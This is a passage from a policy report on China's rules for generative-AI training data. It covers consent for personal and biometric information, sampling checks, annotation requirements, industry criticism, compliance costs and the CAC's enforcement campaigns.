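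The Supreme People's Court has applied this ground to AI. Under Article 6 of its *Opinions*, training on lawfully public personal information within a reasonable scope generally does not violate a person's rights, unless the person has clearly refused. Judges consider how necessary the information is for the model, how sensitive it is, and what use the person could have expected when making it public. The provider still needs consent if the training would have a major effect on the person's rights.

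The exception for refusal is hard to use. TC260-003 likewise bars providers from collecting personal information after someone refuses, but people rarely know which companies are crawling their posts, and none of these texts sets up a single way to refuse them all.

For sensitive information, such as medical, financial and biometric data, the provider needs "separate consent", meaning agreement to that specific use rather than a line in a general user agreement. TC260-003 again allows other circumstances under the law as an alternative, but the alternative is much narrower here. Article 29 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent and lists no other grounds, unlike Article 13, which lists several for ordinary information. Consent is therefore close to the only safe basis for using sensitive information.

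Faces and voices are difficult because they are all over the public web. You Yunting (2026), in *The Supreme Court's New AI Rules Open a Door for Model Training*, describes two readings of the law on faces. Under the first, a face is always biometric and always needs separate consent. Under the second, sensitivity depends on use, so an ordinary holiday photograph isn't sensitive until someone uses it to identify or degrade a person. You Yunting, an intellectual property lawyer, thinks the court prefers the second reading but could not adopt it openly because of the statute. He also doubts that a model can separate the two uses, since one trained on public photographs can easily learn to match faces with names. The court was clearer about voices. Under Article 4, someone who trains on a person's voice without consent and then generates a recognisable imitation generally violates that person's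 rights.

TC260 dropped a separate clause in the October 2023 draft that required written consent or another lawful basis for using biometric information such as faces. The rule on sensitive information still covers biometric information, so the main difference is that the final text doesn't require consent to be in writing. The Personal Information Protection Law requires written consent only where another law or regulation demands it.

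### Checking for consent

GB/T 45654-2025's reference method includes two sampling checks. In the first, an assessor draws at least 1,000 items or 10 percent from the data that the provider has identified as containing personal information, and does the same for sensitive information. This check can't find personal information that the provider has overlooked, so in the second, an assessor draws at least 4,000 items from all the training data and looks for both kinds. Every item with personal information must have the person's consent or another legal ground, and every item with sensitive information must have separate consent or another legal ground.

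The second check allows no errors. If one item in 1,000 contained personal information without a legal ground, a sample of 4,000 would include at least one such item about 98 percent of the time. A provider would have to lower the rate to about one in 5,800 to have even a 50 percent chance of passing. The manual content test, by comparison, allows up to 160 bad items in a sample of the same size.

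If consent were the only route, scraped web text would easily fail, because news stories name people, forum users describe their neighbours, and a company can't realistically contact them all. With "or" in the clause, the provider can rely on the ground for public information, but it must then show that each sampled item was lawfully public and that training was a reasonable use. A web address and a timestamp prove only that the text was online, not that the person in it, or anyone else with the right to do so, put it there. A forum post about a neighbour's illness is even harder to justify, because it contains sensitive information that the neighbour may never have made public.

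GB/T 45652-2025 is stricter and not entirely consistent. Its data collection clause allows consent or another legal ground, but under the corresponding test, assessors check only for authorisation records. For fine-tuning data, another clause requires the person's authorisation for any personal information left after filtering, and mentions no alternative. An assessor who followed the test literally would fail a company for using a professor's public CV without authorisation, even though the law allows it.

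The safest course is to remove personal information from the training data. GB/T 45652-2025 recommends anonymising it or removing identifying details, and requires classifiers that detect private and sensitive information in text. Software can easily find phone numbers and identity card numbers because they follow a fixed format, but names are harder to find. Deleting every name would also leave a model unable to answer questions about who wrote a novel or won an election.

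## How must data be annotated, and how has industry responded to the burden?

After a provider has cleared its raw data, people have to teach the model how to answer by writing replies to sample questions, ranking competing replies or labeling pictures. TC260-003 calls this annotation, and its Chapter 5 sets rules for the workers, their instructions and how their work is checked.

Functional annotation teaches a model to do a task, such as describing Beijing to a tourist. Safety annotation teaches it to respond safely when someone asks for something harmful. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025, 2025) illustrates safety annotation with a user who asks how to download pirated software. The good reply declines, explains that piracy breaks Chinese copyright law, and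 suggests buying the software or using a free legal alternative. The bad reply points out how much money piracy saves, warns about viruses, and gives download addresses. A company can train on the good reply alone, or use both so the model learns to prefer the good one.

Safety data can therefore contain harmful text on purpose, and GB/T 45674-2025 requires only the good replies to be free of risks. The content tests in the main standard, GB/T 45654-2025, have no exception for deliberately harmful replies. Suppose a company trains only on pairs of replies, and 3 percent of the pairs include a deliberately harmful one. If the company's classifier flagged all of those pairs, its data would be at most 97 percent clean and would fall short of the 98 percent required in the technical test. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this, and a sensible assessor would leave the bad replies out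 of the count.

### Workers, instructions and checks

Under TC260-003, a provider must itself train its annotators in the task rules, the tools, quality checks and data security. It must then test whether they understand the rules and can use the tools, recognise safety risks and keep data secure. It must also retrain and retest them regularly, and suspend people when necessary. Nobody may hold two functions in the same task, so the person who writes a reply can't also approve it. The provider must also allow "adequate and reasonable" time for each task, though TC260 gave no figure.

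The written instructions must cover at least the objectives, data formats, methods and quality indicators. A provider needs one set for functional annotation, aimed at accurate, objective and varied data for the field in question, and another for safety annotation that covers all 31 risks. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that providers submit these instructions to the authorities when they register a model, along with their blocked keywords and test questions. Officials can therefore read the instructions, which they can't easily do with a corpus of billions of web pages.

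For functional annotation, the provider checks a sample of each finished batch by hand. If it finds inaccurate content, it has the work redone, but if it finds illegal and unhealthy information, it must discard the whole batch. For safety annotation, at least one reviewer must approve each item.

The rule on functional batches is harsh, since one bad item can make a company lose thousands of good ones. It also gives companies a reason to check fewer items, because TC260 set no sample size. If a batch of 10,000 items contains ten bad ones, a sample of 100 will catch at least one of them about 10 percent of the time, and a sample of 1,000 about 65 percent of the time. The rules don't set a batch size either, so a company can limit its losses by working in small batches.

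### What changed in 2025

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 relaxed several of these rules. The companion standard on annotation restores one of them, but that standard is optional.

| Subject | TC260-003 | GB/T 45654-2025 | GB/T 45674-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of annotators | The provider runs it itself | The provider must make sure it happens | The company ordering the data or the one organising the work runs it |
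| Separation of roles | Nobody holds two functions in one task | Annotator and reviewer must be different people | Annotator and reviewer must be different people |
| Time for each task | Adequate and reasonable | Absent | Absent |
| Coverage of the 31 risks | Required in the safety instructions | Recommended in the safety instructions | Required in the safety data |

Dropping the clause about time is probably the change that most affects the quality of the work. An annotator who has passed every examination can still miss a subtle libel when given only 20 seconds for each reply. GB/T 45674-2025 mentions the pace of work only in its assessment method, where one expected result is that annotators finish promptly.

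Some rules became tighter. The examination must now cover relevant laws, and only people who pass may annotate. An assessor also draws at least ten sets of task records to check that the annotators and reviewers were different people. For safety data, the assessor looks for a record that each item passed manual review. These checks don't require the assessor to reread the items, so the records would still pass if a reviewer had approved everything without looking.

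GB/T 45674-2025 adds two more roles. An arbitrator settles disagreements between annotators, and a supervisor makes spot checks on everyone else. It also gives three figures for safety annotation:

- At least 3 percent of all annotated items should be safety items. This is a recommendation.
- Each risk should have at least 200 safety items, which is also a recommendation.
- If more than 5 percent of the safety items fail their check, the company must discard the batch.

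The April 2024 draft from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China recommended at least 30 percent for fine-tuning data, ten times the 3 percent figure. For a company with a million annotated items, the lower figure means 30,000 safety items instead of 300,000. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each, checking them would take one person roughly half a year (1,000 hours) instead of five years (10,000 hours).

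Small companies gain much less from the change because of the recommended minimum of 200 items for each of 31 risks. That makes 6,200 items, which is more than 3 percent of any dataset smaller than about 207,000. To meet that minimum, a start-up with only 20,000 annotated items would have to devote 31 percent of them to safety, about the same share as in the draft.

The final version also drops a preference for Chinese-made annotation platforms and a test in which assessors would have questioned randomly chosen annotators. The interviews would have been a fairly easy way to check whether annotators' training had worked.

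### Praise, complaints and costs

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, praised the October 2023 draft for being specific. He told MIT Technology Review, in a passage reposted by AIPressRoom, that it gave companies "a rubric or a playbook" for complying with a regulation full of vague requirements. He also described it as an adaptation of China's existing censorship infrastructure. His praise doesn't show whether companies can afford to follow the draft.

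Few critics have publicly objected to the data rules under their own names, and named objections to the 5 percent limit are especially hard to find. The clearest complaint from a company came from Alibaba. In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba asked for a "more open attitude" to training data as long as companies respect red lines on national security, personal information and trade secrets. It wanted regulators to avoid excessive control over what goes into a model and to deal with the remaining risks by restricting outputs and compensating people afterwards. Copyright is not among these red lines, so authors would presumably have to rely on compensation.

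Alibaba has a commercial interest in looser rules, but its argument has some force. Officials can and do question a model before its release, but they can't realistically inspect everything it learned from. However, compensation works badly for some harms. If a model reveals a person's medical history, money can't make it private again, which is presumably why Alibaba left personal information among the red lines.

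Several unnamed Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property are difficult to enforce. L-squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, objected in *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms* to the October 2023 draft's ban on training with blocked information. L-squared called the ban a big impediment because Wikipedia is often an important part of training data and Hugging Face, an American platform, hosts many datasets. The national standard later dropped the ban. ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* argues more broadly that censoring data before training could leave a model with a much narrower range of material to learn from.

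Good figures on cost are scarce. L-squared cites a news report that registration could take two to three months, with one employee contacting regulators almost three times a week. That report covers the whole registration process before TC260 had finished its document, so it doesn't show how much delay the data rules cause. L-squared also predicts that the rules will favour big firms, since most small ones would have to buy content moderation from a company such as Baidu or Tencent. That seems right for the data rules too, because writing annotation instructions and building a classifier cost about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

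Ready-made datasets could reduce the cost, and the government wants more of them. CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) translates a draft policy from April 2026 that describes data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, especially for robots and other systems that act in the physical world. The government issued the final version on 8 June. The plan addresses the quantity and quality of data for particular industries, so its datasets may not suit a general chatbot.

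Wang Xiang, He Dan and Zheng Lei (2026) found in case studies for the Chinese journal *E-Government* that public datasets from local governments are still at an early stage. They attribute the slow progress to officials who don't understand the task, lack incentives, lack the skills, or don't dare to share data because of security risks and compliance worries. Fear of breaking the rules is therefore holding back datasets that would make the rules easier to follow.

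A provider would still have to run its own checks on even a carefully screened public dataset, because the dataset counts as a source. Using one would save money mainly because it would probably pass those checks and need little filtering.

### The companies that helped write the rules

Public criticism is scarce, perhaps partly because AI companies helped draft the rules. TC260 lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, SenseTime and iFlytek among the drafters of TC260-003, along with younger companies such as Zhipu AI and Baichuan. DeepSeek joined the list of drafters for GB/T 45654-2025. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) reports that the committee described TC260-003 as having "achieved a good consensus" among regulators and companies.

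This is decent evidence that big companies considered the rules workable. Engineers at Baidu know how long it takes to check a corpus, and they had a chance to object to a threshold that nobody could meet. But the lists don't show who argued for what, and a company that needs the regulator's approval for its products can't easily refuse to take part or complain afterwards. Alibaba, which helped draft TC260-003, was asking for looser control of training data within two months of its release.

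Some drafters may also gain from strict rules. Baidu can sell moderation to smaller rivals, and a subsidiary of NetEase, which sells compliance services, helped draft GB/T 45654-2025. Their agreement may therefore not reflect the view of the whole industry, though none of this shows that they pushed for heavier requirements.

The best-known case of regulators giving way to criticism concerned models rather than training data. TC260-003 requires a provider building on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt, to choose one that has been filed with regulators. This appeared to rule out foreign open models such as Meta's Llama 3, although some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned the model enough. The draft national standard of May 2024 dropped the rule, and the final standard also omits it. Geopolitechs attributes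 the change to "substantial questioning" from China's AI industry and many experts. That explanation is plausible, since start-ups were already building on Llama, but the regulators did not give it as their reason.

There was no comparable change to the central numbers for training data. The 5 percent limit and the 96 and 98 percent tests all remained. The closest thing to a concession is the cut in safety annotation from 30 to 3 percent. The draft with the higher figure named only three drafting bodies, all state-backed institutions, while the final version also names Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and many other companies. Industry may well have asked for the cut, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

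### Enforcement

Regulators enforce the rules mainly through filing, and they can be stricter than the text. According to Bit Wise, NetEase told clients that provincial offices of the internet regulator, the CAC, often demand better scores than the standard does. NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of the required 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, instead of 95, on questions that a model should refuse. NetEase has a reason to make compliance sound difficult, but its advice is consistent with the authorities' practice of running their own tests before approving a model.

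These examples all concern a model's answers. Training data is much harder to police because the provider runs the checks and keeps the records. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially nobody had hired an outside agency to do the assessment. L-squared suggests that companies could train on data that breaks the rules and hide it. A regulator who only questions the finished model would have trouble noticing, since a good output filter can conceal what the model learned.

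The CAC has also run two national campaigns against the misuse of AI. *China Launches Special Campaign* (Wininger, 2025) reports that the targets of the first, a three-month campaign that began in April 2025, included the use of information that infringes other people's intellectual property and privacy. By June the CAC had removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal content, closed nearly 3,700 accounts and dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (MLex, 2025). It focused on face-swapping, voice imitation and missing labels on AI-generated content.

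The second campaign, announced on 30 April 2026, was closer in subject to chapter 5. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the campaign would examine whether large models had been registered and how safety reviews were handled. The CAC's notice, which appears in English in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, makes training data one of seven targets for the first stage. The problems it lists are lax vetting, illegal and harmful content in the data, sources that don't comply with the rules, and unauthorised use of text, images, audio and video. The CAC also criticises open-source platforms that don't vet uploaded datasets.

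The campaign shows that the CAC treats poor training data as an enforcement matter, but there is little sign so far of penalties for it. On 6 July the CAC announced first-stage results in a case that, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), involved Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek. Digital Policy Alert files the case under content moderation, and a company's involvement doesn't by itself mean that the CAC found fault with its data. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) later counted over 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps that the authorities had removed or penalised. These totals measure action against content and products, so they don't show whether companies complied with the 5 percent limit.

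In its May 2026 introduction to GB/T 45654-2025, the standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, CSET also calls it "unclear how enforceable" the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China. CSET offers no evidence of violations, but the concern about speed is reasonable because the standard requires a provider to have a procedure for repeating its safety assessment after "important" updates to a model without defining which updates are important. A company racing a competitor could add a large new batch of data, call the result a minor update and release it without repeating the assessment.
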